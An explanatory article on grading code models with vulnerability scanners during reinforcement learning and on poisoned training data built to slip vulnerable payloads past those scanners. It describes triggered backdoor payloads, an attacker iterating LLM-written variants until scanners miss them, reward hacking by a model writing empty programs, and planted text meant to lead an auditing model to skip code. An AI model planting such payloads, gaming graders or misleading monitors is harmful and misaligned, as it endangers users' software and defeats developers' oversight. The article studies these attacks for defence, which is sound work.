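# Vulnerability scanners as graders for code models, and poisoned training data built to evade them

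## How scanners are used to grade code, and what an attacker wants

A code model is a language model trained to write computer programs. Developers now do much of this training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task, automatic checks score the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each of these checks is called a grader, and the graders for one task form its grader set. The usual grader is a unit test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

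Unit tests check whether code works, but working code can still have security holes. The natural remedy is to also grade code with vulnerability scanners, programs that examine source code for known kinds of weakness. But an attacker may be able to slip altered material, called poison, into the training data. If they can run the same scanners, they can use a language model to rewrite vulnerable code until no scanner flags it, and the code then gets full marks from the graders.

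### How a model learns from tests

A training task consists of a written request, a software environment for running code, and tests. In the tasks that the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, some tests fail at first and must pass once the work is done, while others already pass and must keep passing.

In each round of training on such tasks, the model samples several answers, called rollouts, to one task. The graders run on every rollout and return a number, the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rewarding answers to competition problems by running them against a fixed set of test cases. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models (networks trained to score answers) at this stage because it had found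 them prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing what the graders were meant to measure. That concern is part of the appeal of fixed tools, including scanners.

The update rule explains why tests alone do so little for security. A common one is GRPO, which *CodeMidas* (2026), a system that builds training tasks out of existing code, combines with rewards from automatically written tests. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

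$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

and training strengthens rollouts with a positive advantage and weakens those with a negative one. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass all the tests. Training strengthens all four equally, including any with a security hole. If all eight pass, the numerator is zero for each of them and the update does nothing to favour the safe ones.

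Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and recommended basing the main reward on running the code for most tasks where that is possible. They also noted that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and the security tests on 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this combined measure. Wu, Ge and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases, so these results are probably a poor guide to everyday code.

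In a smaller case from *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sort the fragments and join them without checking for overlaps. The public tests give credit for correct reassembly but none for refusing a malicious message.

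### One query, written two ways

Consider a shop's website that looks up a customer's orders in a database. Here are two versions of the same Python function.

```python
# Version A: joined strings
def find_orders(cur, customer, item):
    return cur.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
        + "' AND item = '" + item + "'").fetchall()

# Version B: parameterized query
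def find_orders(cur, customer, item):
    return cur.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?",
        (customer, item)).fetchall()
```

Both versions would pass a functional test that stores a few orders, searches for Ann's lamp, and checks that exactly one row comes back. But suppose Ann types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. In version A, the quotation mark after "lamp" closes the string early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition `'a'='a'` is always true, so the query returns every customer's orders. In version B, the database receives the command and the values separately, so it searches for an item with that whole string as its name and finds none.

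This is SQL injection, named after SQL, the language of database queries. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes an attack of the same form and recommends parameterized queries as a fix. The weakness is old and well understood, but it still ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Version A would fail a test with a customer called O'Reilly, because the apostrophe breaks the query, but the tests don't have to include such a customer.

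Scanners check version A in two ways. A security linter matches code against a list of risky patterns. Bandit, a free linter for Python, has a rule for this pattern, documented in *B608*, which looks for SQL-like strings that the program builds from parts. Such a string alone produces a low-confidence alert. If the string goes into a standard database call, as in version A, the confidence rises to medium. Version B doesn't build a string, so the rule doesn't match it.

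A data-flow analyzer follows values through the program from a source, where untrusted input enters, such as a field in a web request. It looks for a path to a sink, a dangerous operation that the input must not reach unchecked. Here the sink is the call to `execute`. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, works this way. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* gives string formatting as the bad example and query parameters as the good one. Semgrep, the third scanner common in this literature, is closer to a linter, and its basic method is to match code against rules that resemble source code.

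The two methods can disagree about the same line. In a 2024 GitHub exchange, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported code that Bandit flagged and CodeQL did not. A respondent explained that CodeQL needs a complete path from user-controlled data to a place where the query runs, so it treats a function that only builds and returns a string as safe. CodeQL also had no model of Pandas, the data library that appeared to be involved, so it could not have followed the data there anyway.

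This matters for grading because many training tasks consist of one short function that contains no web request. Version A on its own has a sink but no obvious source. That may partly explain why Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on one of their benchmarks. They wrote their own detector, which also traces sources to sinks but favours catching more vulnerabilities over avoiding false alarms.

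A false alarm, safe code that the scanner flags, is a false positive. Bandit's rule produces one whenever a program joins strings that are all fixed in advance, since no attacker can influence them. A false negative is a real vulnerability that the scanner does not flag, and the false-negative rate is the share of all real vulnerabilities that it misses:

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{\text{real vulnerabilities missed}}{\text{all real vulnerabilities}}$$

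One ordinary reason a scanner can miss SQL injection, according to MITRE, is that custom functions or outside libraries run SQL commands indirectly, especially when the scanner has no access to their code.

When a scanner is used as a grader, a false positive penalizes a good answer and a false negative rewards a bad one. False positives alone can be a serious problem. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark whose web servers must listen on all network addresses so that the tests can reach them. A Semgrep rule flags that setting. When the models received the alerts, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. If the same rule were used as a grader, no answer could satisfy both the tests and the scanner.

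An attacker cares about false negatives. Most of them are accidents of how a rule was written. A disguised payload is a deliberate false negative, made by rewriting vulnerable code so that scanners no longer flag it but it stays vulnerable.

### Three places for a scanner

Developers can run a scanner to clean the data before training. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit over 113,811 Python functions from public repositories and removed the 6,965 that it flagged, about 6%. They then trained one copy of a small code model on the full set and another on the cleaned set. When asked for a function that checks whether a user exists in a database, the first copy joined strings and the second used placeholders, the same contrast as between versions A and B. This evidence is weak, as Xia and Alalfi acknowledge, because there were only five prompts, and on most of them both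 models wrote code too broken to judge. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also uses a scanner, Semgrep, to clean training data, but specifically to find poison. Semgrep suits this task because it can read loose snippets that would not compile.

During training, the scanner becomes a grader. Yao and colleagues combine it with unit tests in one reward:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

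Here $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests that the code passes, and $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1. The unit tests are necessary because when Yao and colleagues based the reward only on the scanner's result, the model learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

With equal weights, the order lookup from above scores as follows. The last column assumes that an attacker has successfully disguised version A. The last row replaces the scanner with an exploit test, which runs the code and tries to attack it, and assumes that the test tries the right attack.

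| Grader set | Version A | Version B | Version A, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit tests and scanner | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit tests and exploit test | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding the scanner separates A from B, which is enough to train a preference for B, but it does not separate B from the disguised version.

A scanner also can't help distinguish between programs if it flags none of them. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave tests a weight of 0.6 and Bandit a weight of 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, with 20 prompts per model, Bandit found no problems, so the security term was the same for every program. This is unsurprising for competition puzzles, which rarely involve a database or a web request.

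*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) argues that scanners are also impractical as graders because they cover a limited range of CWEs, run too slowly for a training loop, and often need code that compiles. It proposes using a trained model to judge vulnerabilities instead, which is the kind of grader that DeepSeek avoided.

Finally, scanners can check the code a finished model writes. GitHub does this by default. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), CodeQL checks code from the Claude and Codex agents, as it already did for GitHub's own Copilot agent, and the agent tries to fix any problems before finalizing its proposed change. Lunghi and colleagues check even earlier, running Semgrep each time the model completes a line, provided the partial program is valid Python. If Semgrep raises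 an alert, their software deletes the flagged code and lets the model continue with the alert in its context.

### What the attacker can change, and what they want

Public code is the easiest thing for an outsider to alter. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume a developer who trains on code from many repositories. The owner of each repository can put anything in it and inflate its popularity figures so that it looks worth collecting.

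Reinforcement learning gives such an owner more ways to influence a model, because developers now turn repositories into whole training tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that searches public hosting sites for projects and keeps those whose tests all pass in a sealed environment. An AI agent then prepares a task text, a reference solution and tests, and revises them until the reference solution earns full reward and an untouched workspace earns none. Both conditions check only whether the code works, so a reference solution with a security hole can meet them. The repository's owner therefore has some indirect influence over the task text, the solution and the tests, though the agent may remove the flaw as it rewrites the code. An attacker who publishes ready-made training tasks controls all three directly, provided a developer is willing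 to use them.

With this access, the attacker tries to make the trained model write a payload, a particular piece of vulnerable code. Usually the model should do so only in response to a trigger, some text or code in the prompt that is likely to appear in the victim's work. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the payload must appear reliably when the trigger is present, and without the trigger the model must perform about as well as a clean one. A developer who notices a drop in quality may discard the model. Yan and colleagues add that scanners should find nothing in either the poisoned data or the code the model later writes.

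How hard it is to evade the scanners depends on what the attacker knows about them. An attacker who knows nothing has to guess, and succeeds only where the scanners would have missed the payload anyway. An attacker who can query the scanners freely can submit code, see whether it is flagged, change it and try again. This requires only a yes or no answer from the scanner, and a language model can do the rewriting. An attacker who knows all the rules can see which patterns, sources and sinks a scanner covers and write code that avoids them.

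An attacker can easily go from knowing nothing about a popular scanner to knowing it fully. Anyone can run Bandit on their own machine as often as they like, and the rules of both Bandit and CodeQL are public. A developer can still keep private the choice of scanners, the settings and any rules written in-house. Yan and colleagues assume roughly this situation: their attacker can practise on popular scanners but doesn't know which ones the victim runs. They therefore also test their disguised payloads on two held-out scanners, which played no part in building the poison.

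The attacker also has to evade scanners at every stage where they are used. Yan and colleagues make this argument against earlier attacks that hid the vulnerable code in comments, which scanners generally skip. That poison gets through a filter on the training data, but the model later writes the payload as ordinary code, which a scanner on the output can flag. If the graders also include a scanner, it can lower the reward of a task's vulnerable reference solution, and a pipeline like RepoFactory's would then repair or drop the task. The scanner would also lower the reward of every rollout that contains the payload in a form it recognizes.

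Different people may run these checks. The developer filters the data and grades the rollouts, while a customer may scan the output months later with newer rules. A trained model also does not copy its training data word for word, so the disguise must still work when the model writes the code differently.

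## What theory says about scanner misses and about adding more scanners

A disguised payload depends on a false negative, so a developer would like a scanner that has none and never flags safe code. Computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer, shows that no such scanner can exist. Several imperfect options remain, and some help much more than others against an attacker who can keep trying.

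### Why no scanner is right about every program

Under Rice's theorem (1953), no program can correctly answer, for every program, whether it has a given property of run-time behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Being open to SQL injection is one such property. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) note in their textbook *Static Program Analysis* that the theorem applies to Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation. Most ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete.

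A special case has a short proof based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that no program can solve this problem in general. Møller and Schwartzbach apply it to the question of whether a variable always has the same value, but the argument also works for the order lookup from the previous section. Given any program P that doesn't touch a database, we can build a new program that runs P and then version A. The new program is vulnerable only if P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the query. A perfect scanner for SQL injection could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

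Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even if every program it is given is certain to finish. Even very short programs can be hard to analyze. Suppose a program reads three integers and runs version A only if their cubes add up to 42. The program is vulnerable if three such integers exist. Whether they exist was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when mathematicians found them after more than a million hours of computing.

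The theorem covers a program's behaviour, not its text. Bandit can therefore decide whether a file contains a certain pattern, but that is a different question from whether the file is vulnerable. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate, and a scanner could in principle be right about nearly all the code that people write. But it must make infinitely many mistakes, because developers could correct any finite number with a list of exceptions and get a perfect scanner, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't determine whether the mistakes are misses or false alarms, so the designer has a choice.

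### Flagging too much or too little

Researchers call a vulnerability scanner sound if it never misses a vulnerability of the kinds it covers. A scanner that flags every program is trivially sound. A more useful sound scanner treats every path through the code as possible unless it can show otherwise. It would flag the program that runs P and then version A without trying to work out whether P finishes, so it would sometimes flag a safe program.

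People stop reading reports with too many false positives. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) warns that a sound analysis may produce so many false positives that the developer overlooks the real flaw among them. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) notes that designers can usually reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives, and vice versa. It recommends that a practical bug finder produce few false positives so that developers take its results seriously.

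Many tools follow this advice. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, errors in which parts of a program use the same data at the same time without coordination. Its designers deliberately minimized false positives instead of false negatives, as *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) explains. Sonar describes a similar policy for its scanner, SonarQube. A rule doesn't trigger if it can't be applied with high accuracy, and the rule for SQL injection triggers only when the tool can trace the data from input to output. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, says its writers were aware of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make some deliberately unsound choices.

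Withholding uncertain alerts is sensible when a person reads the scanner's output, but in a grader it means the code gets full marks whenever the scanner withholds an alert.

### What each kind of rule assumes

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static analyzers for security. Of these, 40 match patterns, 19 work out the values variables can hold, and 169 follow data through the program. Some do more than one.

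A pattern rule, like Bandit's rule for SQL strings, detects dangerous code by its form. The rule's author has to predict that form, and the rule misses code that does the same thing in a different form.

Constant analysis works out whether a value is fixed and, if so, what it is. It could clear Bandit's false positives on queries built by joining fixed strings. It can also check a security setting that the program first stores in a variable. It assumes that the scanned code sets the value. If the value comes from a settings file or an outside library, the analysis can't determine it, and the designer must decide whether to raise an alert.

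Data-flow analysis assumes that its lists of sources and sinks are complete and that it correctly recognizes the steps that make input safe. It must also make assumptions about code it cannot follow. In Hermann and colleagues' survey, 53 analyzers track data only within a single procedure and ignore or approximate calls to other procedures. Some language features are hard for any such tool. For example, JavaScript's `eval`, which few large JavaScript programs avoid altogether, runs text as code. *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that a practical analysis may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless the tool can work out the text beforehand.

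All these assumptions concern how the code is written as well as what it does. This point has a formal version in abstract interpretation, the theory of analyses that replace exact values with coarser descriptions. An analysis might conclude that a variable lies between 0 and 10 when it lies between 1 and 5. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) uses this example to explain incompleteness, which means that an analysis loses precision on some programs but not on others. In the older work it reviews, a rewrite counts as effective against an analysis if the analysis can no longer establish a property it could establish before.

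Monniaux (2022), writing from a practitioner's perspective in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, also describes how some analyses succeed or fail depending on program details that seem not to matter. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, prove that for any non-trivial analysis of this type, no procedure can perfectly separate the programs that the analysis handles without loss of precision from the rest. A developer therefore can't perfectly identify in advance which programs such a scanner handles precisely in order to trust it only on those.

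Rewriting does not defeat every scanner, though. Abstract interpretation is sound by construction, so a rewrite that makes the analysis less precise causes more false alarms. The rewrite causes a miss only if the tool does not report uncertain findings. Disguised payloads therefore depend less on Rice's theorem than on the decision to suppress those findings.

### Flaws that leave nothing to match

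Version B of the order lookup is safe from SQL injection, but it can still be part of an insecure website. If the site takes the customer's name from the web address instead of from the login, anyone with an account can put Ann's name in the address and read her orders. The query runs exactly as its programmer intended, but the site doesn't check that the person asking is Ann.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty through a similar pair of examples, a search with an SQL injection and a page that returns any invoice by its number. A rule for injection works on any application, because untrusted input must never be able to change a command. But the same invoice page would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices, or where another part of the program has already restricted users to their own. A rule that looks only at the query must flag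 either every lookup of this kind or none. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 real access-control flaws in the paper's benchmark.

Other omissions cause similar problems. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that hashes passwords without a salt, the random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. The program works and passes its tests. A pattern rule can flag a weak function that is present, but it often has nothing to match when a step is missing.

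Confirming that the code contains a check isn't enough either. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found a flaw in a business-intelligence platform where the code calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete an access token, and stops if the user may not. But the code passes the user's own identity as the token's owner, so every token appears to belong to whoever makes the request. They found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in popular applications. In 41 of them the code checked the wrong object, and in 40 there was no check.

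Specialized analyzers can find some missing permission checks. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025) describes MPChecker, which infers which operations are privileged from clues such as logs and access patterns, then searches for ways to reach them without a permission check. According to *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025), other tools need developers to supply the authorization rules or depend on hand-built authorization models. The problem is mostly missing information, because somebody has to specify who may do what. A training task built around one short function may not contain that information, and an attacker who chooses a missing check as the payload may not need to disguise it.

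### Adding more scanners

Since scanners have different rules, an obvious remedy is to run several and reject any code that at least one of them flags. Suppose there are three scanners and each misses 40% of vulnerabilities. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one tells nothing about the others, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.064$$

or 6.4%. False alarms move in the other direction. If each scanner wrongly flags 10% of safe programs, also independently, then a safe program passes all three with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and the set as a whole flags 27.1% of safe code. Requiring two of the three scanners to agree would cut false alarms to 2.8%, but it would raise misses to 35.2%.

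Independence is a strong assumption. In general, the combined miss rate is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_i$ means that scanner $i$ misses the vulnerability. The later factors measure how often a scanner misses the things that the earlier ones have already missed. With individual miss rates of 40%, the combined rate can be anywhere from zero, if no vulnerability escapes all three, to 40%, if all three miss exactly the same ones.

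Suppose that 20% of vulnerabilities are invisible to every scanner, perhaps because they are missing checks, and that each scanner independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each scanner still misses 40% overall, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

| Number of scanners | Missed, if independent | Missed, with a 20% shared blind spot | Safe code flagged, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
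| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 65.1% |

With the blind spot, the last seven scanners catch almost nothing new, but they continue to reject good code.

The survey by Hermann and colleagues gives some reason to expect that different scanners will miss some of the same vulnerabilities. Analyzers concentrate on a small set of well-known weaknesses, such as injection and memory errors, and cover 2.75 CWEs on average. Most also track data flow, so they probably have trouble with some of the same code. But two tools that cover different CWEs complement each other, so a developer who picks scanners for their different coverage will get more from the second scanner than a developer who picks two popular tools with similar rules.

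Rajan (2025) reports a more optimistic result in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*. Rajan proved that four automatic checkers together provide more information about bugs than any one alone, assuming that their results are independent once one knows whether the code has a bug. The correlations between their scores were low, from 0.05 to 0.25, but Rajan acknowledges that these figures don't directly verify the assumption. Low correlations are also expected when checkers look for different things, as these did (correctness, security, performance and style), so they are little evidence about three scanners that all look for security holes. On 99 code samples, the combined system caught 76.1% of bugs and wrongly flagged half of the correct programs.

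### Why repeated tries favour the attacker

A miss rate of 6.4% sounds reassuring, but it describes vulnerabilities that arrive one at a time. An attacker who can run the scanners at home can write many variants of a payload and use only one that passes. If each variant has an independent chance $p$ of getting past all the scanners, the chance that at least one of $k$ variants succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

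With $p = 0.064$, an attacker has a 48% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 99.9% chance within 100. On average, the attacker needs about 16 tries against three scanners, compared with 2.5 against one. This roughly sixfold increase adds little work if a language model writes the variants. Ten truly independent scanners would raise the average to about 9,500 tries, but they would also flag 65% of safe code.

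This calculation assumes that every variant remains vulnerable and passes the functional tests. If only half of them do, the average doubles to about 31 tries. It also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success, which requires access to the same scanners with the same settings and a way to confirm that the code is still exploitable.

The weakest assumption is that the tries are independent. Variants of one payload resemble each other, and a data-flow rule that catches the underlying flow may catch all of them. In the extreme case, 6.4% of payloads get past the scanners however the attacker writes them, and the rest are always caught. The average miss rate is the same as before, but the probability that at least one of 100 variants of a payload gets through is 6.4% instead of 99.9%. A defender therefore can't infer from an average miss rate how long a determined attacker would need.

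Other departures from independence help the attacker. An attacker who sees which variants fail can learn from them, so later tries should do better than random ones. They can also switch to another type of weakness that the scanners cover less well.

An attacker can't run a held-out scanner, so they can't select payloads that evade it. This helps only if the scanner also works differently from the others. If its misses are independent of theirs, it still catches 60% of the payloads that got past the first three. But if it shares the blind spot in the table above, it misses 96% of them, because nearly all the surviving payloads come from that blind spot.

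Even without an attacker, the model in training also makes repeated attempts. Suppose all eight rollouts for a task are vulnerable in different ways, and each has an independent 6.4% chance of escaping the scanners. The chance that at least one escapes is then 41%. If all eight pass the unit tests and exactly one escapes the scanners, that one gets the highest reward in its group, and training reinforces it.

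### Rejecting whatever a scanner cannot prove safe

These calculations assume a scanner that passes code when in doubt. A defender could instead accept only code that an analyzer can prove safe and reject everything else, including code too confusing to analyze. This is consistent with Rice's theorem as long as the analyzer sometimes rejects safe programs. If the proofs are correct, the chance $p$ that a vulnerable variant passes is zero, and it stays zero after any number of tries.

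For SQL injection, such a grader might require every database command to be fixed text, with the values supplied separately. Version B would pass. The grader would reject every command that a program builds from parts, even a harmless one that adds a sort order chosen from a fixed list. It would also have to reject calls to unknown libraries that might run SQL, and features that run text as code. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, handling every language feature soundly usually destroys a general tool's precision, and the imprecision often makes the analysis too slow for large programs.

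A grader can probably tolerate more false alarms than a scanner used by programmers. A programmer may switch off a noisy scanner, but a model in training can't, and may instead learn to write code in a form that the analyzer can prove safe. If the grader rejects every vulnerable answer and a random half of the safe ones, safe answers still score higher on average, so training still favours them, though more slowly. This doesn't work when the grader rejects every correct answer, as with Lunghi and colleagues' web servers, where Semgrep flags a required setting.

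Yang and colleagues built FLINT on the same principle to detect missing and incorrect authorization. A language model lists the places where the code touches stored data and the checks that supposedly protect them. FLINT accepts the list of places as given, because an extra entry can only add a finding. A separate program then tests each claimed check against the code without using a language model. It clears an access only if it can confirm that a suitable check applies on every path to it.

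FLINT also raises many false alarms. On five whole applications with 786 request handlers (the functions that answer web requests), it cleared only 42.6% of the handlers and reported a definite finding for 49%. Yang and colleagues read the 24 findings that FLINT ranked highest and judged that 9 were not real flaws. In a separate test on vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions and 27.2% of the repaired ones, so a grader with that record would penalize more than a quarter of correct repairs.

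The guarantee also rests on five assumptions, including that a permission function that passes FLINT's tests actually decides whether the user may access the object. It covers only the accesses that the language model lists, and the 85.2% figure shows that FLINT still misses some vulnerable code.

Yang and colleagues also told a language model to get the unprotected accesses approved by citing any real code that might pass for a check. The first attempt, made before they had strengthened the system, cleared 3 of the 34 known vulnerabilities it attacked. They turned each hole into a new rule, and with all the rules in place, none of their 34 recorded attempts cleared an access known to be unprotected. But 3 of the 27 later attempts had found a new hole, the last of them in a version the team had already declared final. These attempts changed only the claims about the code. Someone who plants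 poison can also write the code and add text that leads the language model to leave an access off its list, so that FLINT never judges it.

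## How many known vulnerabilities scanners miss

The 40% miss rate in the calculations above was only an example. Researchers measure real rates by running scanners on code whose vulnerabilities they know and counting how many the scanners flag. In the main studies, individual scanners missed between 42% and 99% of the vulnerabilities. Much of that range comes from differences in the test code and in what the researchers counted as a detection.

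### Synthetic test code

Papers that introduce new scanners are a poor source for these rates. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 347 evaluations and found that they rely on custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment, that the vulnerabilities the analyzers detect are rarely exploitable, and that many papers don't report any limitations.

Independent comparisons are more useful. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi, 2024) tested eight scanners on Juliet, a collection of small Java methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built for testing such tools. Each "bad" method contains one known weakness, and its "good" counterparts do the same job without it. For example, one bad method prints a full error trace, which can reveal sensitive information, while the good version prints a generic message.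 The comparison covered 176,451 methods and 112 types of weakness, and took 1.4 million test runs.

According to their documentation, the eight scanners together cover 79 of the 112 types. In the test they found 38, even though a single correct alert was enough for a type to count as found. Even within the types it could find at all, each scanner missed between 42% and 88% of the examples. Four of the eight scanners had a median precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 100% across weakness types. Esposito and colleagues concluded that the main weakness of scanners is false negatives, and that their reputation for false alarms is a myth.

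Their scoring rule favours that conclusion. An alert counts only if it has exactly the right CWE number. Flagging a bad method for a related weakness therefore counts as a miss, and flagging a good method for some other weakness doesn't count as a false alarm.

### Vulnerabilities from real software

Synthetic flaws are often easy to spot, because many of them differ from correct code by a single instruction. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested scanners on 192 real vulnerabilities in programs such as OpenSSL, PHP and FFmpeg, taken from CVE reports (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list of individual flaws). They ran five free scanners and a commercial one that they did not name. The commercial scanner did best, but it missed 47% of the vulnerabilities under the loosest definition of a detection,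 which counted any alert in at least one affected function. It missed 80% under the strictest definition, which required an alert of the right general class in every affected function.

*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free scanners on 165 Java programs with one CVE each. The researchers counted a detection when a scanner named the right weakness in a vulnerable method, and they checked the matches by hand. The best scanner, Horusec, found 21 of the 165. CodeQL found 11, Semgrep 9, and Contrast 1.

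In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) tested five C and C++ scanners on individual code changes rather than finished programs. The 815 changes had contributed to 319 exploitable vulnerabilities. This setup is closer to grading a code model, where the scanner checks code the model has just written.

The scanners in the studies by Lipp and Li date from 2022 or earlier. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested newer versions on a much larger scale, using 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half of the snapshots were vulnerable and half contained the fix. They ran three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, an analyzer from Meta, and one version of Semgrep. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the scanner raised at least one qualifying alert in the files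 the fix changed. Even by this loose standard, the 2026 release of CodeQL missed 79% of the vulnerable snapshots, the 2026 release of Infer missed 91%, and Semgrep missed 53%.

| Study | Code | Scanners | What counted as a detection | Missed by one scanner | Missed by all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues | Synthetic Java | 8 | Exact CWE in the right method | 42–88%, within types it can find | Not given |
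| Lipp and colleagues, loosest | 192 real flaws, mostly in C | 6 | Any alert in one affected function | 47% (best scanner) | 30% |
| Lipp and colleagues, strictest | Same | 6 | Right class in every affected function | 80% (best scanner) | 69% |
| Li and colleagues | 165 real flaws in Java | 7 | Right weakness in a vulnerable method | 87–99% | 71% |
| Tang and colleagues | About 10,000 vulnerable C and C++ snapshots | 3, in 7 versions | Any qualifying alert in the changed files | 53–96% | Not given |

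### Alerts that survive the fix

CodeQL's 2021 release missed 93% of the vulnerable snapshots, and the tool seems to have improved a lot since then. But Tang and colleagues also ran every scanner on the fixed code.

| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
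| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Newer releases of CodeQL flag more vulnerable code because they flag more code overall. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable snapshots clearly more often than fixed ones.

Many alerts on vulnerable code are unrelated to the known vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, the 2024 release of CodeQL flagged an overflow check in both the vulnerable and the fixed version. The fix concerned an empty message header and did not change that line. When Tang and colleagues examined the projects where a scanner's score had fallen furthest between years, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts touched a line that the fix had changed. These projects were extreme cases, so the proportions may be higher in others. Some alerts on fixed code may point to other real flaws.

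Li and colleagues found the same problem under much stricter matching. The seven scanners they tested made 72 correct detections in total, counting a flaw once for each scanner that found it. In 41 of the 72, the scanner still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it.

Flagging vulnerable and fixed code at similar rates may be worse for a grader than a high miss rate, because training favours safe code only if safe code scores higher. A grader that gave full marks whenever the 2026 release of CodeQL raised no alerts would give them to 79.3% of the vulnerable versions in Tang and colleagues' snapshots and 78.7% of the fixed ones, so the model would learn nothing about these vulnerabilities.

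Short training tasks should give a clearer signal, since a single function leaves less room for unrelated alerts. These alerts are a bigger problem for tasks set in whole repositories. If a file already contains code that the scanner flags, every rollout that leaves it there gets the same penalty, and an all-or-nothing reward like Yao and colleagues' no longer separates safe rollouts from vulnerable ones. A developer could avoid this by counting only the alerts that the model's changes introduce.

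### Why the rates differ so much

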